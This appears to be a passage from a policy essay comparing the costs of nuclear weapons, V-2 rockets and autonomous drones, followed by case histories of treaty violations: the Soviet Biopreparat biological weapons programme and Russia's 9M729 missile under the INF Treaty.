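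The timing supports Neufeld. The rocket programme was small while Germany still outwardly observed the treaty. The large sums came after Hitler openly abandoned the treaty's military limits in 1935, when the army could order as many guns as its factories could make. Becker also recommended long-range rockets "in the first place as gas weapons", and the treaty forbade Germany to have poison gas, so he can hardly have been looking only for a legal weapon. The gap in the treaty may have helped rockets get their first small budget, but it does not explain the large sums later spent on Peenemünde.

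Fear of a missile race helped sustain the programme, even though no other country was racing. In December 1939, Dornberger argued that France, Britain, the United States and Russia were all developing long-range rockets with military support. The following year, he noted that there had been no news of the American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard since 1938, and suggested that the US War Department had stepped in. Neufeld finds that Dornberger had no intelligence to support the idea of a large American missile programme. The other powers' lack of interest could not reassure the German army, because the army did not know about it. Dornberger was also competing for steel and workers, so he had a reason to emphasise the threat whether or not he believed in it.

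### What later entrants paid

Pakistan started with far less money than the wartime powers. In February 1975, officials asked Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto for $450 million to process uranium, build a centrifuge plant and start designing a weapon. *The Price of Nonconventional Security*, by the economist Asim Bashir Khan (2016), converts this to $17.2 billion in 2015 dollars. But American prices rose only about 4.4 times over those forty years, so the correct figure is about $2 billion. Khan probably applied Pakistani inflation to a sum in dollars. Two billion is about a fifteenth of Ord's modern figure for the Manhattan Project, although it was an initial request and not the total cost.

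Nobody outside Pakistan's nuclear weapons and missile programme knows its total cost. Khan cites a Pakistani official's estimate of $3.2 billion since the early 1970s and another writer's estimate of $12 billion for 1978 to 1989 alone. Neither explained how he reached his total.

Khan's own estimate of the running costs for 2014–15 is a little over $1.1 billion. It combines the spending of Pakistan's atomic energy, nuclear regulatory and space agencies ($600 million), nuclear-related imports ($172 million) and pay for 120,000 staff ($381 million). Khan calls the total about 1 percent of GDP, but Pakistan's GDP was then roughly $270 billion, so the share was about 0.4 percent. The estimate includes some civilian nuclear power and space research, but it would miss anything hidden elsewhere in the military budget.

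South Africa built six nuclear bombs and later dismantled them. Its government said in 1993 that the programme had cost about 800 million rand, then roughly $250 million. That would make the arsenal very cheap, but the figure depends on the government's own account.

By the 1980s, a state that wanted rockets could buy a whole factory. Arms Control Wonk's *Dialing for Proliferation Dollars* (2010), by the missile analyst Geoffrey Forden, gives two prices in 2010 dollars. A multinational consortium offered Iraq a plant to make the Badr-2000, an advanced missile, for $185 million. Nobody built the missile, so the real price might have been different. North Korea reportedly charged Syria $300 million for a factory to make Scuds, a Soviet-designed missile. Forden suspects the factory was really for a larger missile, the Nodong.

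If Germany spent half a billion wartime dollars on the V-2, it spent $5 billion to $8 billion in modern money, depending on whether one uses Stine's or Ord's conversion. The two factories cost between 2 and 6 percent of that. Their buyers were paying for a design that someone else had already developed, or expected to develop with the buyers' money. North Korea had already paid its development costs, so selling the know-how was almost pure profit. Forden thinks this may be why it was willing to sell factories as well as missiles.

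A state could spend even less by importing finished missiles. Forden estimates that a Scud and its launch vehicle cost $220,000, though his evidence is what an American collector reportedly paid for one. Pakistan bought long-range missiles from North Korea in the 1990s. A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment laboratory, reportedly said the deal cost less than $50 million, while another account gives a figure of $200 million.

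The most recent figures for nuclear weapons spending are in *Premeditated* (2026), a report by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). It estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent $118.8 billion on their arsenals in 2025. The United States spent $69.2 billion of that, more than the other eight combined. Some of the other figures are only rough estimates, made by applying a rule of thumb to a military budget.

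| State | Spending in 2025 | How ICAN arrives at it |
|---|---|---|
| China | $13.5 billion | 4 percent of estimated military spending |
| France | $7.7 billion | The government's budget for nuclear deterrence |
| India | $2.8 billion | 46 percent of the military research budget, doubled |
| Pakistan | $1.5 billion | 10 percent of military spending |
| Israel | $1.2 billion | 5 percent of military spending, adjusted to leave out its recent wars |
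| North Korea | $656 million | 6 percent of military spending, assumed to be 35 percent of national income |

The North Korean figure is the weakest. ICAN starts from South Korea's estimate of the North's national income in 2024, 44.4 trillion South Korean won. It takes 35 percent of this as military spending, a share that a South Korean think tank estimated in 2009, and then takes 6 percent of the result. (The report prints the military total as 1.55 trillion won, but its own arithmetic requires 15.5 trillion.)

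The 6 percent comes from Blair and Brown's *World Spending on Nuclear Weapons Surpasses $1 Trillion per Decade* (2011). They put the North Korean programme at $500 million, about 6 percent of the country's military spending, and warned of wide margins of error. At that time, North Korea had tested two bombs and could not deliver one by long-range missile. ICAN now estimates that it has about 60 weapons, but still assumes that they take the same share of the military budget. If that share has doubled, the real cost is twice ICAN's estimate.

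Even at double the estimate, North Korea would be spending about 2 percent of what the United States spends. It can spend so little because a small nuclear arsenal can deter a much larger one, so a new nuclear state can pay for a small arsenal without ever matching its rival's spending. By contrast, the V-2 with an ordinary warhead could have made a difference only in very large numbers, and Dornberger himself thought that the 900 a month Germany planned to fire could not have won the war in 1944.

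### What the high price did

Eight decades after the first nuclear test, only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because of the price. All five major powers of the Second World War began atomic research during the war, but only the United States finished a bomb before it ended. Neufeld thinks that even with a working design, Germany would have been very unlikely to build the separation plants while the Allies were bombing it. But price alone cannot explain why so few states have acquired the bomb since. Dozens of countries richer than Pakistan have no bomb. Many have an ally's protection, have accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or see no use for the weapon.

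The cost also made programmes easier to notice for anyone who was looking. In November 1939 an anonymous informant told the British about rocket experiments and a research station at Peenemünde. According to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, British intelligence had more urgent problems and learned practically nothing more about the rockets for three years. Then aerial photographs revealed what was going on at the large site, and in August 1943 about 600 bombers attacked it. The Germans moved production underground and fired the V-2 from mobile launchers, which the Allies could not find. Dornberger recalls one regiment that stayed in the same firing position in Holland for four months without being attacked.

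The Manhattan Project was even larger, yet Stine notes that congressional leaders gave it effectively unlimited funding in 1944 while remaining "completely in the dark". Its $2 billion cost was inconspicuous in a war that cost the United States $296 billion. Ord writes that in 1940 the Soviet Union noticed that prominent physicists had stopped publishing and inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb. That same year, Dornberger wrongly drew a similar conclusion about American rocketry from Goddard's silence.

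Expensive programmes also needed materials that few suppliers had. By the end of the Second World War, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. A uranium shortage held back the Soviet Union, and the uranium it captured in Germany brought its first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. This control could not last, because low-grade ore is common. Later efforts to withhold missile technology were weak for a different reason, which was that a single supplier in need of money, such as North Korea, could sell what the others refused to.

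The strongest evidence against relying on high costs to prevent acquisition is that some of the poorest states have paid them. By ICAN's figures, North Korea's national income is about $1,200 a person, and it spends about 2 percent of that income on nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of American GDP in its most expensive year. Pakistan was spending about the same share in 2014–15, in peacetime and four decades after its officials first asked for money. These numbers are rough, but they suggest that North Korea carries a heavier burden than the United States did at its wartime peak. Blair and Brown write that France once spent up to 30 percent of its defence budget on its nuclear programme, and that China at first spent nearly all of its defence budget on its programme. The Chinese figure is hard to believe because China also had to support an army of millions.

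Khan believes Pakistan should spend more on schools and hospitals, but he describes its nuclear programme as an investment that prevents war with India. A government that sees nuclear weapons this way will find the money for them. The high price mainly gives its neighbours time to respond. Pakistan's officials asked for their $450 million in 1975, and the country did not test a bomb until 1998.

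## What autonomous weapons cost, compared with bombs and rockets

An army can order most of the parts for a small attack drone from civilian suppliers and have one flying within weeks, while Pakistan took 23 years to build a nuclear bomb. But the price of one drone is a poor guide to the cost of keeping up with a rival that builds millions.

### What one weapon costs

The cheapest attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) quadcopters, which a pilot steers into the target using the picture from the drone's camera. Press reports often price the simplest ones at about $500. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, calculates that more than 130 FPVs cost as much as one Javelin, an American anti-tank missile. The Pentagon requested $490 million for 1,509 Javelins in its 2027 budget, or about $325,000 each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget*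 (2026). At that price, Davis's ratio implies that an FPV costs up to $2,500.

These drones are cheap mainly because civilians buy the same parts. Davis writes that a satellite navigation receiver now costs 0.13 percent of what it did in 1980, when the US Army's portable model cost as much, in today's money, as a typical house in Mississippi.

Long-range one-way attack drones fly hundreds of miles and explode on arrival. One of them, the American LUCAS, is modelled on Iran's Shahed and costs about $35,000. Interceptor prices vary far more. In Ukraine, small interceptor drones reportedly cost a few thousand dollars. The Pentagon requested $13.96 billion for 3,203 PAC-3 MSE missiles for the Patriot air-defence system, or about $4.4 million each.

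| Weapon | Approximate price | What chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| Simple FPV | $500 to $2,500 | The pilot |
| Computer for autonomous guidance | $250 to $2,000 extra | Depends on the software |
| LUCAS | $35,000 | Usually people, before launch |
| Small interceptor drone | A few thousand dollars | Usually the pilot |
| PAC-3 MSE | $4.4 million | The Patriot battery, which can fire automatically under supervision |

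The guidance prices are Nvidia's list prices for developer kits in its Jetson Orin range of small computers, from the cheapest in late 2024 to the most powerful. An army buying in bulk might pay less, but would also have to pay for software.

### Which of these weapons are autonomous

An ordinary FPV is not an autonomous weapon. Many newer ones have terminal guidance: the pilot marks a vehicle and the software follows it for the last part of the flight, even if the radio link fails. A person has still chosen the target, so the Pentagon would class such a drone as semi-autonomous. A LUCAS that flies to coordinates entered before launch is closer to a slow cruise missile. That may change, because the Pentagon has chosen Shield AI to add its Hivemind software to LUCAS, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*. Of the weapons mentioned so far, the Harpy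 and the V2U best fit the definition of an autonomous weapon.

Davis doubts that small drones can do much computing on board yet. He calculates that a drone could carry an Nvidia H100, a chip made for data centres, but could power it for only about ten seconds. Most drones therefore rely on a ground station for the analysis. But his example is more relevant to running a very large model than to recognising a tank, which doesn't require a data-centre chip. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, report that Ukraine uses Jetson Orin computers at scale to run models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models.

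The extra computer can cost more than the rest of the drone, but it may still save money. Suppose a $500 FPV hits its target one time in ten, a rate that Davis uses as an example. Each hit then costs $5,000. With a $250 computer the drone costs $750, and the computer pays for itself if more than 15 percent of the drones hit. With a $2,000 computer, more than half would have to hit. If jamming causes most of the misses, an army has a financial reason to let the drone finish the attack alone. A restrained state could instead do what some pilots do and steer the drone through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it, which carries a signal that jammers cannot block.

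### What it costs to stop a drone

The cost-exchange ratio compares the cost of an attacking weapon with the cost of stopping it or of replacing what it destroys. Ukraine's 2025 drone campaign offers a rough estimate of the attacker's cost. Ferguson writes that Ukraine made more than 800,000 successful drone strikes that year, a third of them against soldiers and the rest against weapons, vehicles and buildings. Davis puts Ukrainian production at about four million drones a year, or roughly five drones per successful strike. At $500 to $2,500 a drone, each successful strike cost about $2,500 to $12,500.

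This estimate is rough. The count of strikes comes from Ukraine, some of the four million drones were for reconnaissance, and a hit does not always destroy the target. Even so, a modern tank costs several million dollars, so an army could spend ten times the estimate to destroy one and still spend far less than the tank cost. Davis cites reports that FPVs caused half of Russia's losses of T-90 tanks. Destroying a pickup truck might cost about as much as the truck itself.

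The defender's costs depend heavily on which weapon it uses. A PAC-3 missile costs about 125 times as much as a LUCAS drone. If a rival spent $112 million on 3,203 drones at the LUCAS price, a defender that fired one PAC-3 at each would spend almost $14 billion and use up every PAC-3 the Pentagon requested for 2027. If the defender instead used two $3,000 interceptor drones against each, it would spend about a sixth of what the attacker did. The Lowy Institute's *Cheap weapons reshape the character of war* (2025) predicts that lasers and railguns will also make defence cheaper, though both need a great deal of power.

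Shooting down a drone can still be worth it when the cost ratio is poor. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS told Task & Purpose that Iran had shown how "$100,000 drones" could destroy radars worth millions. Some cost far more. House appropriators cut four new Patriot radars from the 2027 request, a reduction of about $510 million, or almost $130 million per radar. Spending $4.4 million to save one makes sense as long as the defender has enough missiles left for the next drone.

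The larger danger for the defender is running out of interceptors. Davis draws on the naval researcher Wayne Hughes, who modelled missile attacks as salvos in which a defence can stop only a limited number of missiles. Suppose the northern state can shoot down 60 drones at once. If the southern state sends 100, 40 get through, and if it sends 200, 140 get through, so doubling the attack multiplies the hits by three and a half. This favours the side that can build more drones and makes it more expensive for the other side to keep up.

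### What the unit price leaves out

If one drone in ten hits its target, the army has to buy ten drones for every hit, and jamming already causes a large share of the misses. The army also has to pay the crews, because nearly every flight has a pilot. If each of Ukraine's four million drones flew once over a year, there would be about 11,000 flights a day. A more autonomous drone needs less of a pilot's time, so the saving on crews may matter more than the price of the computer.

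Guidance software learns from examples, and the best are recordings of real attacks. Davis quotes a Ukrainian developer who talks of giving an AI two million hours of video, or about 228 years of footage. Ferguson considers China badly short of such data because it has not fought a war since 1979. However, countries can gather some data in peacetime. Gupta and Reddie describe a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers.

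Drones themselves made up less than a third of the $53.6 billion that the Pentagon requested for drones and related needs for 2027. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) breaks the request down into $16.9 billion for drones, $14.4 billion for defences against drones, $13.5 billion for getting supplies through under attack, $4.5 billion for software and other technology to let drones work together, and $4.3 billion for staff and administrative systems. The Pentagon would need some of the other items, particularly the defences, even if it had no drones of its own.

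Even the world's richest armed forces, which could easily buy individual drones, had great difficulty turning them into a large autonomous force. In August 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a programme to field thousands of drones within two years. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains that these were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. Defense One writes that the chosen drones had persistent technical problems and were too expensive and slow to make in large numbers. Some were little more than concepts, and the Pentagon never obtained software that could command large groups of different models. It closed the programme in late 2025.

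### The Pentagon's $54 billion request

Replicator's work passed to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon had set up in 2025. The group received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026, and in April 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for fiscal year 2027. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* calls this an increase of more than 24,000 percent.

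That percentage exaggerates the change. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the new sum combined "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance, and the group's director, Marks (2026), testified in March that it was already using money from an earlier one-off bill. A better comparison is the total for drones and defences against them. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the Pentagon sought $16.5 billion for these in 2026 and about $75 billion for 2027, about four and a half times as much.

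The group's $54.6 billion alone is more than the entire Manhattan Project cost, even after adjusting the estimates by Stine and Ord for later inflation. It would be a much smaller share of the economy, about 0.16 percent of GDP compared with 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project in its most expensive year. The Pentagon could also take up to five years to spend most of it.

Congress had not provided the money by late November. All but $1 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. The House, the Senate Armed Services Committee and the House Appropriations Committee each backed only the $1 billion in the regular budget. The Senate Armed Services Committee also wanted to withhold some of the group's funds, along with some of the defence secretary's travel money, until the Pentagon delivered overdue reports.

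Senate appropriators were more generous. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* lists another $3 billion in regular funding for the group, apparently bringing its total to $4 billion, about 7 percent of the request but nearly 18 times what the group received the year before. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that one-off sums are a bad way to pay for lasting needs. The Pentagon had committed only half of the defence money in the previous reconciliation bill almost a year after Congress passed it.

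Another reconciliation bill looked unlikely. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion package was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Chris Coons, the leading Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for one, as Beinart reported in *Coons* (2026) on 23 November. Congress had not yet settled the regular 2027 budget either.

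The dispute was about how to pay for the weapons, so this was not unilateral restraint. Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had already said in June that he was prepared to give up some expensive weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones if reconciliation failed. A rival that saw only the smaller budget could mistake it for a decision to hold back.

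### The cost of keeping up

Estimates of drone production are rough and count different things. Davis puts Ukraine's output at four million a year, while Ferguson puts it at 10,000 to 20,000 a day, or 3.7 to 7.3 million a year. Ferguson adds that President Volodymyr Zelensky expected ten million in 2026. Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. Both presidents had reasons to make their countries' output sound impressive. For China, Ferguson cites a forecast of 8 to 15 million in 2026 but does not separate military drones from civilian ones.

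The United States was far behind. According to Ferguson, in December 2025 it planned to increase production to 300,000 military drones by 2027. In October 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, spoke of hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones that year and millions in later years, but much of that depended on money Congress had not approved.

Buying ten million drones a year at $500 each would cost $5 billion, about as much as India, Pakistan and North Korea together spend on nuclear weapons each year, by ICAN's estimates. That sum covers only the cheapest pilot-steered drones and excludes the crews and the explosives experts who arm them. A state that can easily afford one drone may therefore be unable to afford as many as its rival has.

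Davis explains part of this with Jevons's paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased demand for coal. If the price of a drone falls from $1,000 to $500, an army that used to buy one million may find enough new uses to buy three million. Its spending rises from $1 billion to $1.5 billion. The rival has to respond to the larger number of drones, so a fall in the unit price can raise the cost of matching them.

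Drones also go out of date quickly. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, a Pentagon budget official, told reporters that drones were changing within weeks, and Ferguson says the same of Ukrainian models. A large stockpile may be worth little by the time its owner needs it. But the owner's engineers will have spent that time learning what works, and its factories will be ready to make the next model.

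Building those factories takes time. A state that started at 300,000 drones a year and doubled its output every year would need about five years to reach ten million. A wartime economy might grow faster, as Ukraine's drone industry did, but it would first need a supply of motors, batteries and chips. At a March hearing on the American small-drone industry, a senator warned that success would require attention to every component (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026).

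### What North Korea's nuclear budget would buy

ICAN estimates that North Korea spends $656 million a year on nuclear weapons. That would buy about 1.3 million FPVs at $500 each, or about 18,700 long-range drones at $35,000 each. Adding a $250 computer to each FPV would reduce the number to about 875,000. If North Korea divided the money as the Pentagon proposed to divide its $53.6 billion, it could afford only about 410,000 of the $500 FPVs.

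These purchases would give North Korea far less destructive force than its nuclear weapons do. If each long-range drone carried 50 kilograms of explosive, all 18,700 would carry about 935 tonnes. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, and North Korea has perhaps 60 nuclear weapons. Its enemies also have to fear that a single nuclear weapon will get through, whereas they could shoot down most of the drones and repair much of the damage from the rest.

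The drones would be more useful in a border war. North Korea could use them to destroy individual vehicles and supply depots, which are too small to justify a nuclear weapon. But if it used them as fast as Ukraine expected to build drones in 2026, 1.3 million would last about seven weeks. The nuclear weapons can deter an attack for years without being fired, and the yearly estimate leaves out most of what North Korea spent to acquire them.

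### Bombs, rockets and drones compared

Nobody has published the entry cost of a simple autonomous drone, but a rough estimate is less than $4 million. That would cover twenty engineers for a year at $150,000 each and a thousand test drones at $750 each. The total is about one five-hundredth of what Pakistani officials first requested for their nuclear programme. A drone developed on that budget might work badly in fog or attack the wrong vehicle. Replicator's difficulties suggest a reliable weapon that can work with the rest of an army would cost much more.

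| | Nuclear weapons | Long-range rockets | Autonomous drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | About $2 billion in Pakistan's first request; $22 billion to $30 billion for the Manhattan Project | $5 billion to $8 billion for the V-2; $185 million to $300 million for a factory bought abroad | Perhaps a few million dollars for a simple model |
| Matching cost | Up to $69 billion a year to equal the United States, but a small arsenal can deter a large one | High with ordinary warheads, because a state needs thousands | Billions of dollars a year for millions of drones |
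| Time to a first weapon | Six and a half years from the discovery of fission; at least 23 years in Pakistan | About ten years for the V-2; less with a purchased design | Probably months, if the state already has engineers and parts |
| Visibility | Large plants and tests, though wartime secrecy hid the first programme | Visible test sites and factories; mobile launchers are hard to find | Low in development; obvious once used in large numbers |
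| Dependence on civilian industry | Limited, mostly through nuclear power | Limited, mostly through space launch | Very high |

The modern cost figures for bombs and rockets use different base years, but the columns differ by far more than any correction for inflation. Development time is the least certain entry for drones, because a team that can make one find a tank on a test range may need years to make it reliable in battle.

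The low entry cost of autonomous weapons gives a restrained state more possible rivals, since a government that could never afford a nuclear bomb might acquire autonomous drones within a year. Few of these rivals could match a major power's output, but for some, a few thousand drones could be enough to hold a disputed valley or shut an airport.

The northern state may also be able to reverse its decision faster than a state that has given up nuclear weapons. How fast depends on what it has kept. If it gave up only autonomy and still makes pilot-steered drones, it has the factories, crews and video, and mainly needs to add computers and software. If it gave up all armed drones, it would have to convert civilian factories and train pilots while its rival was producing at full speed. A state without a civilian drone industry would have to import nearly everything. Ferguson notes that China dominates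 the world's drone manufacturing, so for some states the supplier would be the rival or one of the rival's friends.

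## Treaties in which one party cheated

A state that can rearm quickly still has to find out that its rival has armed. Washington and Moscow twice agreed to give up a kind of weapon that Moscow then developed in secret, although Russia now denies both violations. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme for two decades after signing a ban, and the United States never went back to such weapons. But when Russia developed a banned missile, the United States left the treaty and began building missiles of the same class.

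### The American decision to give up germs

Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or toxins to kill or sicken people, animals or crops. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years and converted its facilities, as Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The Soviet Union had promised nothing in return, so the American restraint was unilateral at first.

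Britain, which had already dropped its own programme, proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons, but the Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union then negotiated the final text and removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspections. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

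The United States gave up little that it wanted when it closed its biological weapons programme. It did so because the weapons "lacked military usefulness", according to a statement quoted in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Germs take days to make anyone ill, and the wind can carry them back to the army that released them. The United States also had nuclear weapons, and Nixon said he would answer a germ attack with those, according to his speechwriter, William Safire.

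### Biopreparat

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme. It created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that answered to a directorate of the military's General Staff. Its scientists were to use the new methods of genetic engineering to make germs that could defeat vaccines and antibiotics.

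The best-known figures for the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme come from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director until he left for the United States in 1992. In *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999), he told Congress that more than 60,000 people had worked on biological weapons "to varying degrees", about 32,000 of them at Biopreparat's 40 facilities. The larger figure is about half the Manhattan Project's peak workforce, but it covers a much longer period. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in the whole programme. Slides for a book presentation at the University of Maryland (2013) reject some of Alibek's other claims, such as his suggestion that the Soviet Union used germs against German troops in 1942.

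The programme's budget is still secret. Alibek spoke of "billions of dollars" for Soviet and Russian biotechnology research, but he gave no dates and did not separate weapons from civilian work. If each of the 60,000 people cost $10,000 a year in pay and equipment, the total would have been $600 million a year. That is only a guess at the scale, since many worked on weapons only part of the time and Soviet prices are hard to convert into dollars.

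The Soviet Union gained surprisingly little from this effort. Seven or eight reserve factories could have made thousands of tons of germs within a year of being ordered to start. But Leitenberg writes that the weapons in storage in 1990 still contained ordinary strains, because the engineered ones were not yet in production. The bombers that would have delivered them, using spray tanks or cluster bombs, could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska. Zilinskas points out that secrecy also meant the weapons had no deterrent value, since a weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. The Maryland slides raise the possibility that this was simply a procurement programme "run amok".

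### How the programme came to light

The convention had no inspectors, and the programme was hidden inside a real civilian industry. Each institute had one cover story for the public, about medicine or farming, and another for most of its employees, about defence against enemy germs. The Maryland slides report that only 30 of the 4,200 employees at Vector, an institute in Siberia that worked on viruses, had clearance to know that the work was offensive. An inspector could have interviewed hundreds of people there without meeting one who had that clearance.

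The first strong clue that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats replied that the complaints were damaging the convention and détente. Proof of a much larger programme came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, his information showed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

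The American and British governments kept the matter private at first. Leitenberg counts up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 when senior officials from the two countries pressed Soviet leaders to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. When Alibek brought a draft reply to Viktor Karpov, the deputy foreign minister, Karpov told him that he knew none of it was true.

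Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, and Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its military laboratories. Before allowing any such visit, its negotiators then demanded access to American military medical laboratories abroad and agreement on a long list of definitions. The talks ended in 1996. After Vladimir Putin came to power in 1999, Russia took back Yeltsin's admission and, according to Zilinskas, has since maintained that the Soviet Union did only defensive research. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, which makes it harder to establish when the cheating ended than when it began.

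### Why the Soviet Union cheated

Some of the evidence points to opportunism. The Maryland slides describe the end of the American programme as a chance for the Soviet Union to gain a one-sided advantage, and the timing fits. In the late 1960s, when the American programme was still large, the Soviet one was achieving so little that commanders considered ending it. It grew after the Americans had stopped. A state that armed only to match its rival would have expanded its programme while the American one was large and cut it back afterwards.

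However, genetic engineering was emerging in the same years. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up with Western molecular biology. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would refuse to pay for ten medicines but would fully support one weapon. Zilinskas is not sure that the quotation is genuine, but he reports that nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the most influential advocate. Many of the scientists also thought the weapons were meant for use against China, which had fought border battles with the Soviet Union in 1969. Neither motive depended on what the United States did with its biological weapons.

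There is also evidence that Soviet officials feared an American program, or at least talked as if they did. KGB officers told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still making biological weapons. In August 1972, the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons facilities that the United States was turning into cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial.

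American officials had encouraged this suspicion. From about 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they had a double agent report that the United States had kept a secret offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in 1971, and the messages stopped in the middle of that year, a few months before the Soviet decision.

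Historians have given different answers about how much harm the messages did. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history of the programme as suggesting that the false reports may have led to the great expansion of Soviet anthrax production. Two years later, Leitenberg wrote that the reports had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He relied on interviews with former officials and scientists, and on Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 that never mention the American messages. The lack of any mention in papers that late is weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. Both statements could be true, because a government that had already decided to cheat might still have made more anthrax in response to a false report.

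Zilinskas's account of the debate inside the Soviet military is more useful for judging the effect of American restraint. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the biological weapons programme, had to overcome colleagues who thought that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Zilinskas thinks that Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case, and infers that Smirnov responded by claiming that the Americans had moved their work to universities and private companies. If he is right, American restraint gave the programme's opponents an argument that its supporters had to invent an American programme to answer. The relevant documents are classified, so this is a reconstruction. Zilinskas also thinks that senior intelligence officers knew there was no such American programme, in which case they were exploiting other people's fear rather than acting out of fear themselves.

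### Why the United States did not respond in kind

Until 1979 the United States had little reason to respond, because it did not know about the violation. After 1989 it knew, but its rival was collapsing, and Western leaders did not want to weaken Gorbachev further. The years between are the better test, because the United States suspected a violation and relations with Moscow were bad for much of that time. The United States did not resume an offensive programme in those years, even while the Reagan administration was rapidly increasing defence spending.

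Stocks of American anthrax could at most have deterred a Soviet anthrax attack, and the United States already had nuclear weapons for that. Resuming production would also have meant leaving a convention that bound many other countries. The case fits Lamberth and Scharre's finding that arms control works best for weapons of little military value.

The United States put its effort into defence instead. By 1999 it was vaccinating troops against anthrax and had equipment that could detect four kinds of germ. Alibek complained to Congress that an attacker could see from such narrow defences which germs to avoid. American planners had Iraq and terrorist groups in mind as well as Moscow, but these measures still show that a state can respond to a forbidden weapon without acquiring it.

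If there had been a war, people might have judged this restraint very differently. Zilinskas writes that NATO countries were poorly prepared for a biological attack. No such attack came, so the United States never found out how much harm its ignorance could have done.

### The missile treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspectors could check compliance until 2001, when the treaty's inspection period ended. After that, each side relied on its own intelligence.

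The treaty did not limit missiles on ships and aircraft, so the United States could still aim at the same targets with sea-launched Tomahawk cruise missiles, and Russia had similar weapons. Land-based launchers are cheaper than warships and easier to hide, so both sides gave up something useful, but neither was left defenceless.

In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of developing a forbidden cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. In 2017 American officials said that Russia had begun to deploy it. Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, explained in November 2018 how Russia had disguised the tests. Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher over less than 500 kilometres. Each kind of test could pass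 as legal, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile land-based missile with a forbidden range. The tests began in the late 2000s, roughly five years before the public accusation.

Russia said that the missile's range was below 500 kilometres, and its defence ministry displayed one near Moscow in January 2019. In July 2014, the same month as the American charge, Russia had also complained about the MK-41 launchers at American missile-defence sites (NTI, 2019). On ships, these launchers can fire Tomahawks. The Congressional Research Service (2019) listed adapting them for land-based Tomahawks among the Pentagon's options, so the Russian worry had a technical basis, but this does not show that the United States had ever put a forbidden missile in one of the launchers.

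Outsiders could not settle the dispute about the 9M729's range by looking at the missile in an exhibition hall. Stronger evidence came in October 2025, when Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the missile at his country. Ukrainian officials reported that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

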